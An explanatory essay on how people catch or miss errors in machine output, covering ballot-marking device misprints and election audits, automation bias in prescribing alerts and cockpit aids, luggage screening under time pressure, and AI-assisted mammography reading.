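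On 7 November 2023, the ballot asked voters to answer yes or no on whether each of two Pennsylvania Superior Court judges, Jack Panella and Victor Stabile, should keep his seat. An ES&S employee had made a labelling error while programming the machines, so the printed card showed each judge's answer under the other judge's name. The bar codes were correct, so the count was also correct.

| The voter chose | The card showed | Could the voter see the error? |
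|---|---|---|
| Panella yes, Stabile yes | Panella yes, Stabile yes | No |
| Panella no, Stabile no | Panella no, Stabile no | No |
| Panella yes, Stabile no | Panella no, Stabile yes | Yes |
| Panella no, Stabile yes | Panella yes, Stabile no | Yes |

*Voting machines in Northampton County printed ballots with errors* (Walker, 2023) reports that the county's testers had tried only "yes-yes" and "no-no" before the election. Neither combination could reveal the error, but one split vote would have. Voters did cast split votes, and reports of the error came in from around the county on election morning. The county had poll workers warn all voters about the problem before they cast their ballots. It also asked a court to extend voting by an hour. The judge declined but let the county keep using the machines.

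Nobody counted how many people split their votes or how many of them noticed the error, so there is no detection rate to compare with the mock elections. But the error appeared on every split ballot in the county, so even a low rate would have been enough to expose it. If 1,000 people had split their votes, 66 would have reported the error at the unaided Ann Arbor rate of 6.6%. Someone who wants to keep one judge and remove another also probably has a reason, and may remember that choice better than one between two unfamiliar names.

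The voters' complaints were also easy to confirm. Anyone who chose yes for one judge and no for the other, at any machine in the county, would get a card with the same error, so officials didn't have to decide whether a particular voter had pressed the wrong button. As with a wrong entry in a supermarket's price file, one complaint could reveal the cause of all the errors.

People also carried out the testing that should have caught the error, and hardly anyone had checked their work. For *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes* (Walker, 2024), a reporter spent nearly 14 hours going through the county's records and found that more than 150 documents or sets of documents were missing. Over 200 checklists were blank on the back, and none had a supervisor's initials. One inspector had answered "no" to every question, which would mean that the machine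 had failed every test. The inspector hadn't written down the machine's serial number, so nobody could find out whether the machine or the form was wrong. The county has since redesigned the checklist and added a section for supervisors, and the state now specifies which combinations of votes counties must test.

The same machines had failed differently in 2019, their first year in the county. They left out the bar codes for some contests, as Appel recounts in a 2026 post for Princeton CITP. The words were still printed, and voters didn't notice the missing bar codes, since they had no reason to know how many a ballot should have. The machines also had a calibration error that pre-election testing had missed. The chair of the county's Democratic Party told Walker that the county had relied on a feature that made the machine generate its own test ballots. Presumably nobody touched the screen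 during such a test, so it couldn't show whether the screen registered touches in the right place.

After the 2019 election, officials told voters they could disregard the bar codes because people would recount the words. In 2023, they told voters to disregard the words because the bar codes were right. Both instructions made sense at the time, but a voter who heard both might wonder which part of the card was their vote. A hand recount of the words in 2023 would have given each judge the other's result.

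### Suffolk County's hidden lines

Suffolk County, New York, switched from hand-marked ballots to the ExpressVote XL in 2026 and first used it in the June primary (Ferrette, 2026, *Long Island has new voting machines. Here's how to use them*). Princeton CITP describes a new problem there, in which the machines did not move the card far enough down behind the glass for voters to see the bar codes or the printed vote for governor. Appel, a long-standing critic of the machine, doesn't say that it printed or counted any Suffolk votes wrongly. But if it had misprinted the vote for governor, no voter could have caught the error on the card. The hidden part was the top of the ballot, and people in Ann Arbor were most likely to notice errors in prominent contests near the top.

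Civic groups had objected to the machines before the county bought them. ES&S replied that post-election audits had shown the ExpressVote XL to be "100% accurate", as Newsday's *Suffolk County OKs purchase of new voting machines* reports. An audit that compares the cards with the machine's count can support that claim about the counting, but it can't show that the cards matched voters' choices on the screen. Neighbouring Nassau County also replaced its equipment in 2026, but it bought new scanners and still has voters mark their ballots by pen.

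### How many complaints to expect

Bernhard and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how many voters would complain if machines misprinted enough ballots to change who won. Each polling place has 1,000 voters, and one candidate leads by 1%, or ten votes. A misprint that turns a vote for the leader into a vote for the rival narrows the gap by two, so five uncorrected misprints erase the lead.

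Let r be the correction rate, the share of misprinted ballots that voters notice, report and replace. If the machines misprint N ballots, N(1 − r) of them stay wrong. For five to stay wrong, N must be 5/(1 − r). Voters complain about a share r of these, so:

complaints = 5r/(1 − r)

| Correction rate | Misprinted ballots per 1,000 voters | Complaints per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (Ann Arbor, no help) | 5.4 | 0.35 |
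| 20% | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |
| 85.7% (Ann Arbor, slate and question) | 35 | 30 |

At the lowest rate, about seven in ten polling places would receive no complaints if complaints were spread at random. Raising the rate helps much more when it is already high. Going from 6.6% to 14% adds less than half a complaint per polling place, while going from 80% to 90% adds 25. This is because every corrected ballot adds a complaint and also means that another ballot has to go wrong before the result changes.

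The Georgia figures suggest a rate near the top of the table. Even if everyone who looked for more than five seconds would have caught a misprint, and nobody else would have, r would be 19% and each polling place would have received about 1.2 complaints. But Joe Biden won Georgia by just under 12,000 votes, so misprints could have decided the result only if about 6,000 of them had gone uncorrected. At a correction rate of 6.6%, about 420 voters across the state would have complained. The absence of any reported misprints is therefore fairly good evidence that misprints didn't decide the result, and better evidence than the looking times. It isn't conclusive, because voters who blame themselves for a wrong printout may ask for a new ballot without reporting a fault.

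Poll workers also replace ballots for voters who have made ordinary mistakes, and these "spoiled" ballots make it harder to see a real problem. If 1% of voters spoil a ballot, a polling place with 1,000 voters replaces ten in a normal election. One or two more wouldn't suggest a problem, but another 20 would be hard to miss. An election office that watches the number of spoiled ballots is also a checker. It has to choose a criterion for how many is too many, and will either miss some real faults or raise some false alarms.

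Counting spoiled ballots works better with more voters, because random variation is then smaller in proportion to the total. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2022) calculates how many voters a contest needs for the election office to have a 95% chance of noticing a changed result and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm (a d′ of about 3.3). A contest needs 893,176 voters if the margin is 1%, the normal spoilage rate is 1% and 7% of affected voters ask for a new ballot. If 25% ask, it needs 71,911. The calculation assumes that the office knows its normal spoilage rate exactly, although the rate varies with the ballot and the election. The median turnout across US election jurisdictions was 4,470. The method may therefore protect elections for governor or senator, but it can't do much for town council elections.

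### Alert voters, live audits and proof

Researchers who broadly accept this arithmetic still disagree about whether everyone should vote on BMDs. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials need only a few alert voters to check their ballots, and someone to track spoiled ballots while people are still voting. If the number of spoiled ballots rises, officials can send auditors to find out why. The Houston experiments by Kortum, Byrne and colleagues support the first part of this argument, since most people who looked at the paper found an error and reminders made many more people look.

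Wallach's second safeguard is the live audit. During voting hours, an auditor enters a set of test votes on a machine that voters are using, prints the ballot, compares it with the script and keeps it out of the ballot box. If a machine misprints a share p of ballots, the chance that n such tests catch at least one misprint is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it misprints 1% of ballots, 300 tests give a 95% chance and 500 give a 99.3% chance. Wallach estimates that Harris County, Texas, with 1.2 million votes, could run about 500 tests with a team of two trained auditors for each of its 52 early voting centres. Each team would do about six tests during the two weeks of early voting and about three on election day.

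Auditors have several advantages over voters. They have a list to compare with the paper, expect that there may be errors, and can take their time. The 2022 participants made almost no mistakes under these conditions. Auditors' test votes also aren't secret, so other people can watch them enter one name and see the machine print another.

Live audits are less likely to catch faults in small contests, as Wallach acknowledges. If a fault altered 400 of the roughly 9,000 votes cast in the city of Baytown, 300 tests spread across Harris County would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. In a jurisdiction with the median turnout of 4,470, 23 wrong ballots could shift the margin by just over 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, auditors would have to check about 12% of all the printouts, according to *They may look and look, yet not see*, which means testing every machine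 several times an hour. The choice of test votes also matters, since a thousand more "yes-yes" tests in Northampton County would not have found the fault there.

Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that even if many more voters checked their ballots, a voter who found a misprint still couldn't prove that the machine made it. They call a voting system *contestable* if a software fault that changes the result always produces evidence that the public can examine. They call it *defensible* if officials can publicly demonstrate that a correct result is correct, whatever problems occurred. They think BMDs are neither contestable nor defensible.

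They illustrate this with a machine that alters 5% of votes. Suppose a tenth of voters check carefully and half of those notice the error. Then 0.25% of all voters, or one in 400, ask for a new ballot. If officials cancel the election over so few complaints, a small group could overturn any result by making false ones. If officials investigate, they may find a fault, but they can never show that there wasn't one. Even if they find one, only the voters who noticed the error will have corrected their ballots. The other affected voters will have cast wrong ballots, and a recount can't recover what they wanted.

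Wallach accepts that last point. He compares a serious attack to Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey and New York just before the 2012 election, and says that states need emergency laws that let them rerun an election. Appel and colleagues reply that repeat elections are expensive and may delay an official's inauguration or attract different voters. If the county uses the same machines, the second election could fail in the same way.

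So both sides agree that only a new election can repair a result once enough misprinted ballots have been cast. A governor might well order one if auditors had watched a machine misprint a test ballot, but it is hard to imagine a governor doing so because a few hundred voters said their ballots were wrong. Wallach's argument therefore depends more on live audits than on alert voters, who mainly help by showing auditors where to look. In Northampton County, voters' complaints led to proof without a formal audit, but only because the fault was easy to reproduce, which testers can't count on when a fault is intermittent.

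Appel and colleagues conclude that anyone who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so. Voters make mistakes with a pen, but no software is involved in marking the ballot. The scanner may miscount, but officials can detect this with a *risk-limiting audit*. People read a random sample of the paper ballots, and if the sample doesn't support the result, they count all the ballots by hand. If the reported result is correct, an audit with a 5% risk limit needs a sample of roughly seven divided by the margin, which is 70 ballots for a 10% margin and 700 for a 1% margin. If machines misprinted the ballots, the same audit would only confirm what they had printed.

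Westchester County, New York, had a failure of this recoverable kind in November 2026. Most of its scanners rejected hand-marked ballots on election day because a local contest had changed and the machines still had the old programming. Voters put their ballots into emergency bags for officials to count later. The fault was obvious, and the paper still recorded each voter's choices. Allies of President Trump still called it an attempt to steal the election, without offering evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump allies accuse Democrats of stealing elections after ballot scanner problems*.

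Marking ballots by hand has drawbacks too, even for voters who can use a pen. In Broward County, Florida, in 2018, the printed ballot put the US Senate contest under a long column of instructions, and Wallach notes that many voters may have missed it. Ambiguous marks also lead to disputes, though Appel points out that Minnesota's close 2008 Senate race had only 234 ambiguous ballots among 2.4 million.

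Disability organisations object to offering BMDs only to people with disabilities, Adler reports, because poll workers would then get little practice with the machines and might not maintain them properly. If the printed ballots look different from the others, officials may also be able to tell how the few people who used BMDs voted. Verified Voting, an election security group, proposes that polling places offer both hand-marked ballots and BMDs, and encourage a variety of people to use the BMDs, for example by inviting every twentieth voter to do so.

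Complaints about misprints are much harder to dismiss as normal with such a mixture. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 voters in a polling place use BMDs. All five uncorrected errors must then fall among those 50 people. At a correction rate of 20%, the polling place still receives 1.25 complaints on average, but they come from 2.5% of BMD users instead of 0.125%. If fewer than five people use the machines, misprints can't close a ten-vote gap at all.

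The two sides are closer to agreement on machines like the ExpressVote XL, which both print and cast the ballot. Wallach limits his defence mostly to BMDs whose printed ballots voters carry to a separate box, and says that combining the two functions in one device creates additional security concerns. Appel and colleagues say that no public election should use such combined machines.

### The complaints of October 2026

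During early voting for the 2026 midterm elections, voters in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas complained on social media that they had tapped one candidate's name and seen another light up. Some concluded that the machines were rigged to favour Republicans. Election officials attributed almost all the complaints to voters touching the wrong part of the screen or to screens that needed recalibrating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging*. They also said they had received no more complaints than in earlier years.

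The officials are very probably right about these cases. People often mistype on a touchscreen, and a wrong name highlighted on the screen is easy to see and correct. The voters in these reports were generally able to cast the votes they wanted. A printing fault would put the wrong name on the paper after the screen had shown the right one.

One complaint from Bexar County, Texas, did concern the printed ballot. Margie Garcia told the television station KSAT that she had carefully reviewed her choices on the screen and then found a different Senate candidate on the printed ballot, which she said she doesn't normally check. She told a poll worker, received a new ballot, checked that one too and cast it.

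Garcia may have touched the wrong name and missed it on the review screen, as over 60% of voters missed changes in Everett's experiment. Or the machine may have printed a name she hadn't chosen. The ballot would look the same in both cases, which is the problem Appel and colleagues describe. The county said such reports are "almost always" due to touchscreen sensitivity and that it was talking to the manufacturer. Garcia found the error before casting her ballot, so the cause made no difference to her vote. The county said state law offers no recourse once a voter has cast a ballot.

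Touch errors are so common that one complaint like this is weak evidence of a fault. But the elections administrator in Kendall County, Texas, told reporters that voters cause the problem "100% of the time", by tapping the wrong part of the box or pressing so hard that the screen loses its calibration. An office that believes this will also dismiss complaints about a real fault. In signal detection terms, its criterion is so strict that it can never record a hit (a real fault correctly identified). Some voters had the opposite bias. One man conceded that his mother-in-law might have made a mistake but still concluded that people were tampering with the election.

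Better records would help distinguish voters' slips from machine errors. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that poll workers record the machine, contest and candidates involved in each complaint, and take complaints seriously even when voters blame themselves. Slips of the finger should be scattered over many contests and usually land on a neighbouring name, whereas a labelling error like Northampton's produces the same complaint about the same contest all over the county. Social media posts can't show such patterns reliably. Many of the October complaints came from Democrats, but polls found that many Democrats had lost trust in election results, so the pattern may only reflect who was suspicious enough to post.

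### Codes that voters cannot read

Many BMDs, including Georgia's, print a voter's choices both as words and as a bar code or QR code. The scanner reads only the code, so a voter who reads every word may still not have checked the vote that will be counted. In New York, Common Cause and several voters asked a court to overturn the state's approval of the ExpressVote XL for this reason. They argued that if the words had been right and the bar codes wrong in Northampton County in 2023, probably nobody would have noticed.

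*Decision and Order/Judgment* (O'Connor, 2026) sets out the state's reply. Thomas Connolly, an official of the state election board, said that scanners don't read the names on hand-marked ballots either, only the positions of the filled ovals. Douglas Kellner, one of the board's commissioners, had argued in 2021 that critics of bar codes were "missing the point", because voters can verify the words, though not the code, and auditors count the words.

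Kellner's argument holds if voters check the words and auditors then read enough ballots to catch a mismatch. Both checks are needed because voters can't see an error in the bar code and an audit won't reveal an error in the words. Adler likewise concludes that bar codes add no fundamentally new weakness if officials carry out risk-limiting audits. The audit also has to be able to affect the result. When *They may look and look, yet not see* examined Georgia's rules, the state audited one contest every two years, and the audit could not legally change the result.

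Voters could in principle decode the QR codes. Los Angeles County publishes a key that voters could use with a phone app to decode its ballots. Adler doubts that many would do this, because so few read the printed words. Colorado decided in 2019 to replace the codes with printed ovals, which at least let voters see the marks that the scanner reads.

Georgia's legislators voted in 2024 to ban QR codes from the official count starting 1 July 2026, but they did not find a replacement. *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026) reports that they met in a special session a week before the deadline and postponed the change until 2028. Some voting rights activists had asked for a delay, fearing that a hurried change would cause confusion at the polls. The bill also introduced hand recounts for eight statewide offices, such as governor, but only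 when the race is one of the first two on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point. Democrats objected that hand counts are slower and more prone to error, and could cast doubt on legitimate results. The new recounts do not cover the US Senate or House, so a close result in Georgia's 2026 Senate race, one of the most prominent in the country, could not have triggered one.

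## Automated alerts in prescribing: workload and time pressure

Voters can find a misprint by reading the paper because they know whom they chose, but a doctor who enters a prescription into a hospital computer often has no such knowledge. For example, a doctor might add an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient who takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding more likely. Many prescribing systems will display an alert, and the doctor can then remove the painkiller or override the alert. But the software may have no rule for that pair of drugs, in which case the doctor can miss the danger. It may also raise an alert about a drug that is safe for this patient, which can lead the doctor to withhold a useful treatment.

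### What wrong alerts do to prescribers

Lyell and colleagues tested both failures in a 2017 experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave each of 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine invented patient cases. For each case, the student read a short history and entered a list of drugs, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

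For three patients, the students knew the alerts were switched off. For another three, the software flagged only the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe drug instead. The students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen or from the alert. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

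| | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With wrong alerts, the students withheld the safe drug almost three times as often as the dangerous one. If withholding a drug counts as flagging it, their d′ for these two drugs was about 1.5 without alerts, 3.0 with correct alerts and −1.1 with wrong ones. The negative value means that the wrong alerts influenced their decisions more than their own knowledge did.

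Even so, imperfect software can prevent more harm than it causes. At the rates in the table, alerts would reduce the number of dangerous drugs prescribed if the software flagged at least 41% of them. People may check less when the software is better, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation makes the bias worse. But even if prescribers missed every dangerous drug that the software missed, it would only have to flag about 56% of dangerous drugs to do more good than harm. The harm from false alerts isn't offset in the same way, because correct software didn't significantly reduce the number of safe drugs that students withheld. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) likewise report that most research finds that decision support improves overall performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

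The rates may not carry over to a hospital, because the students had little experience of prescribing and no real patient depended on them. The software was also wrong for half the patients it was switched on for, far more often than "occasionally". The students had little chance to learn this, because nobody told them afterwards which alerts had been wrong.

### Looking less, and looking without seeing

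In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) studied how students checked prescriptions, using the prescribing system's record of which drug reference entries each student opened and for how long. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the software had failed to flag it than when the software was off. Those who didn't open it were more likely to miss the danger, so part of the problem, as with printed ballots, was that people did not look.

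But students often made errors even after opening the relevant entry. Of the students working without alerts, 35% missed the danger despite opening the entry that described it, as did 46% of those with wrong alerts. When students opened the entry for the safe drug, which contradicted the alert, 45.9% still withheld the drug. Some may have skimmed the entry or opened it for another purpose, such as finding the dose.

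The experiment also varied the workload. A simple case listed three drugs and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while a complex one listed eight drugs and nine facts. A simple case therefore had 12 possible clashes, either between two drugs or between a drug and a fact, and a complex one had 100. Yet when the alerts were wrong, students missed 79.2% of the dangers in simple cases and 75.0% in complex ones. They missed 79.3% in a third set of cases, in which the researchers interrupted them with a dose calculation. Lyell and colleagues suggest that partly completed orders on the screen helped the students resume their work.

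The students adjusted to the extra work by reading less about each drug, though no time limit forced them to. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, but the share of time spent on the reference fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. They therefore read for roughly a minute in both, although the complex cases had more than twice as many drugs.

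Surprisingly, students who missed a dangerous drug had a lower measured cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes, than students who caught it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* describes this result, which comes from a 2018 analysis by the same three researchers. They also found that complex cases were more demanding, as they had intended, and that load did not differ between students who obeyed a false alert and those who rejected it.

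A low load here probably means that the student was making little effort. Reading the entry and comparing it with the patient's history takes more work than treating the absence of an alert as proof of safety. The analysis doesn't show that giving prescribers more to do would make them more careful. All three papers also draw on the same 120 students, so they aren't three independent confirmations of the bias.

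### Simulated flights and the cost of verification

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found the same bias almost twenty years earlier, in a study of simulated flights published in 1999. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that this difference should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design.

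The students with the aid kept the aircraft symbol on target no better than the other group did, and they found the work just as difficult, which suggests that they were not using the attention the aid freed to fly better. Errors were more closely related to how students saw the aid's role. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made.

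An earlier experiment had suggested that people become complacent about a machine only when they have other things to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. Participants also had to notice any malfunction the system missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

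After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected far fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. But when watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system. Many researchers concluded that automation bias requires doing several tasks at once.

The review by Lyell and Coiera casts doubt on this conclusion because it found the bias in single tasks that were complicated to verify. They selected 40 studies from 890 papers and rated how complicated it was to verify the machine's output in each task. In their view, a second task matters because it takes attention away from verification, but verification can be demanding enough by itself.

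A missing alert did more damage in prescribing than in the simulated cockpit. This is to be expected, since a gauge needle in the red zone is visible at a glance, while a prescriber has to open a drug's entry, read it, and compare it with the patient's conditions and other drugs. The medical students caught 50.9% of the dangerous drugs without alerts and 22.2% with wrong alerts, a 56% reduction. The corresponding reduction for Skitka's students was 39%.

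Two experiments with such different people and tasks can't settle the matter, and other evidence for the idea is limited. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few of them reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. The complex prescribing cases should also have produced more bias than the simple ones, but they didn't. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of case were too similar in difficulty, since students without alerts missed nearly half the dangers in both. The difficulty may also lie in understanding what one entry means for one patient, which doesn't get harder as the list gets longer.

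### Five seconds to search a suitcase

The medical students could take as long as they liked, unlike most doctors on a ward. Several experiments on time pressure have used airport luggage screening, where each decision is quick and the right answer is known. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images for a gun or a knife. Each person judged 240 images, half of which contained a weapon, and had either ten or five seconds for each.

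The researchers showed participants the whole image for a fifth of a second and then covered it in grey. Participants searched by moving a small window over it with the mouse, so the study could measure how much of the image each person uncovered as well as what they decided. The researchers measured sensitivity with a statistic related to d′ that doesn't assume bell curves of equal width.

| | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
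|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Criterion | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Share of image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

When an image contained no weapon, people under time pressure uncovered less of it before deciding that it was safe. They also did worse when a weapon was somewhere unexpected. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. People with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter, while those with ten seconds found weapons equally well wherever they were.

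The criterion also became stricter. Some of this shift may have come from the scoring, because the researchers counted running out of time as a "no weapon" answer, which made slow people look reluctant to flag. A luggage scanner would have the same effect if it let the bag through when time ran out, but not if it stopped the belt.

Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by about 4. A stricter criterion alone would have reduced false alarms, but sensitivity had fallen too. When there was a weapon, hurried people uncovered about as much of the image as the others but moved across it faster and missed more, so they evidently took in less of what they uncovered. A supervisor could tell hurried screeners to report anything doubtful, which would catch more weapons but also produce more false alarms. The screeners would probably need more time per bag to regain their ability to tell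 a knife from a pen.

For half the images, participants also saw a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. The aid made them slightly less accurate overall (86.3% against 88.3% without it) and more willing to report a weapon, as might be expected given that nearly all its errors were false alarms. It did not significantly change their sensitivity. Benk and Miller found the same pattern with GPT-4's recommendations in people who were not under time pressure.

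Advice affects whether people catch errors, but these averages can obscure that because the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice can cancel out when researchers combine them. Lyell and colleagues found such large effects in prescribing because they analysed correct and wrong alerts separately.

Time pressure did not make the luggage screeners rely more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues contrast this with several experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which people under extreme time pressure followed a machine more closely. They point out that those experiments imposed much tighter limits and that their own task was fairly easy. Following a machine more closely can improve results if the machine is better than a hurried person. The screeners' aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.59, which was worse than people with ten seconds but better than people with five. The five-second group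 might have gained from relying on it more, though they would then have caught fewer of its mistakes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes it as an open question which type of AI assistance works best under time pressure. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw AI advice only some of the time relied on it more than people who always saw it. If the same is true in hospitals, showing doctors fewer alerts to save time may also make them less critical of each one.

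### A second person, prompts and training

An obvious remedy when one checker misses errors is to add a second. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone while the rest worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

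On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people each watched as carefully as one person alone and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss only about 9.5% of events (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 out of six. But pairs did not perform significantly better than people working alone, probably because both people have the same aid and each can leave the watching to the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people who watched alone.

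Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this made no significant difference. The study also compared three kinds of training. Crews taught only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Crews told that they must verify followed 3.31, but this difference was not statistically significant. Crews taught about automation bias, including its two kinds of error and how to prevent them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group.

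None of the training reduced the number of events that crews missed when the aid displayed nothing. A wrong instruction at least gives people an occasion to check. When the aid displays nothing, they have to remember on their own to look at the gauges, and a lesson before the flight may have little influence by then. Similarly, in the mock election in Ann Arbor, an instruction at check-in had no significant effect on whether voters found the misprint.

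Warning people about a machine's errors may also change where they look more than how much. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on software-assisted hiring, participants could open several levels of information about the applicants. In the first task, those who had learned that the system made errors clicked an average of 22 times on the second level's detail pages, compared with 12 for the control group. But they spent only 121 seconds on that level's main pages, compared with 234 for the control group. Over the three kinds of page the researchers timed, the warned group spent about 231 seconds and the control group about 310. People varied widely within each group, so the extra clicks are only weak evidence of deeper checking.

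Letting people experience the machine's failures might work better than describing them. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests this, since people whose system kept changing noticed more of its failures. However, Lyell and colleagues list exposure to failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify among remedies that have had little success. Exposure presumably helps only if people realise that a failure has occurred. The medical students each saw three faulty sets of alerts, and many apparently never realised that the alerts were faulty.

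### Accountability and a first answer

If people check less because they feel that the machine is responsible, holding them accountable should help. Experiments have had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an automated aid. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

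Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tried something similar with airline pilots and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Perhaps professional pilots, unlike students, already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Careful pilots may also both check more and feel more responsible, in which case trying to instil the feeling would achieve little. In the hiring experiment, people told they were responsible for the decision spent about as long on the applicants' pages as the control group.

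When the pilots explained their decisions, many remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so their accounts were a poor guide to what they had checked. Doctors may give equally unreliable answers when a hospital asks whether they verify alerts.

Another remedy is to show the advice only after people have examined the case themselves. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested this with luggage images and time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the advice came before people inspected the image, the shorter limit reduced their performance whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only among people without an aid. But people and aid together still mostly did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that people rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

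Prescribing software already shows its alerts after the doctor has entered the drug. The medical students still withdrew the safe drug in 64.3% of cases. A first answer is useful only if people form a judgement when giving it, however, and the students had copied the drug from a list and may not have considered whether it was safe until the alert appeared.

Goddard and colleagues came closer to this by asking general practitioners which drugs they would prescribe for invented patients, before and after seeing the software's advice. The doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). The 5.2% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was correct and those where the doctor was wrong from the start, so comparing it with 64.3% can't show how much a first answer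 helps. A fair test would give the same wrong alerts to two groups of prescribers and require only one group to judge each drug before seeing the alert.

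## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI: rare findings and wrong advice

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer look at every image, whereas many voters never read the machine's output. The images are mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Radiographers usually take two views of each breast, because in a single view overlapping tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and call her back for more tests if they suspect cancer. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads them.

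Most mammograms are normal. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that 874,391 women took part in Dutch screening in 2024. Radiologists recalled 20,002 of them, of whom 6,303 had cancer. Doctors find about 2,200 more cancers a year in women who had a negative result within the previous two years. So about 1% of the women had cancer, and screening found roughly three quarters of the cases. Radiologists were not at fault for many of the remaining cases, since some tumours grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram.

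Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, the share of cancers found, not d′. The Dutch figures give a hit rate of about 74% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, so d′ is 2.8 and c is 0.75. The radiologists tell cancers from normal tissue well but need a lot of evidence before they recall anyone.

AI software now reads many mammograms too. If it misses a fifth of cancers, two mammograms in 1,000 contain a cancer that it missed. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At that miss rate, a radiologist who reads 250 women's mammograms a week would read one with a missed cancer about every two weeks.

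### Why people miss rare targets

For *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect. Unlike the lapses of Mackworth's radar watchers, whose signals came and went, it occurs even when people can look at each picture for as long as they like.

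The main cause seems to be that readers change their criterion, requiring stronger evidence of cancer when it is rare. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should do this. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is 20 times as common in mammograms with cancer as in normal ones. If half of all mammograms contain cancer, the odds are 20 to 1 that a mammogram with this shadow does. If 1% do, the odds are 20 to 99, a chance of about one in six. But missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so the criterion that minimizes mistakes may not minimize harm.

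Another explanation is that people get used to answering "no" and press the button too soon. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* attributes this idea to Fleck and Mitroff, who found that people could catch their mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. This may not explain the misses of radiologists, who have to do more than press a key.

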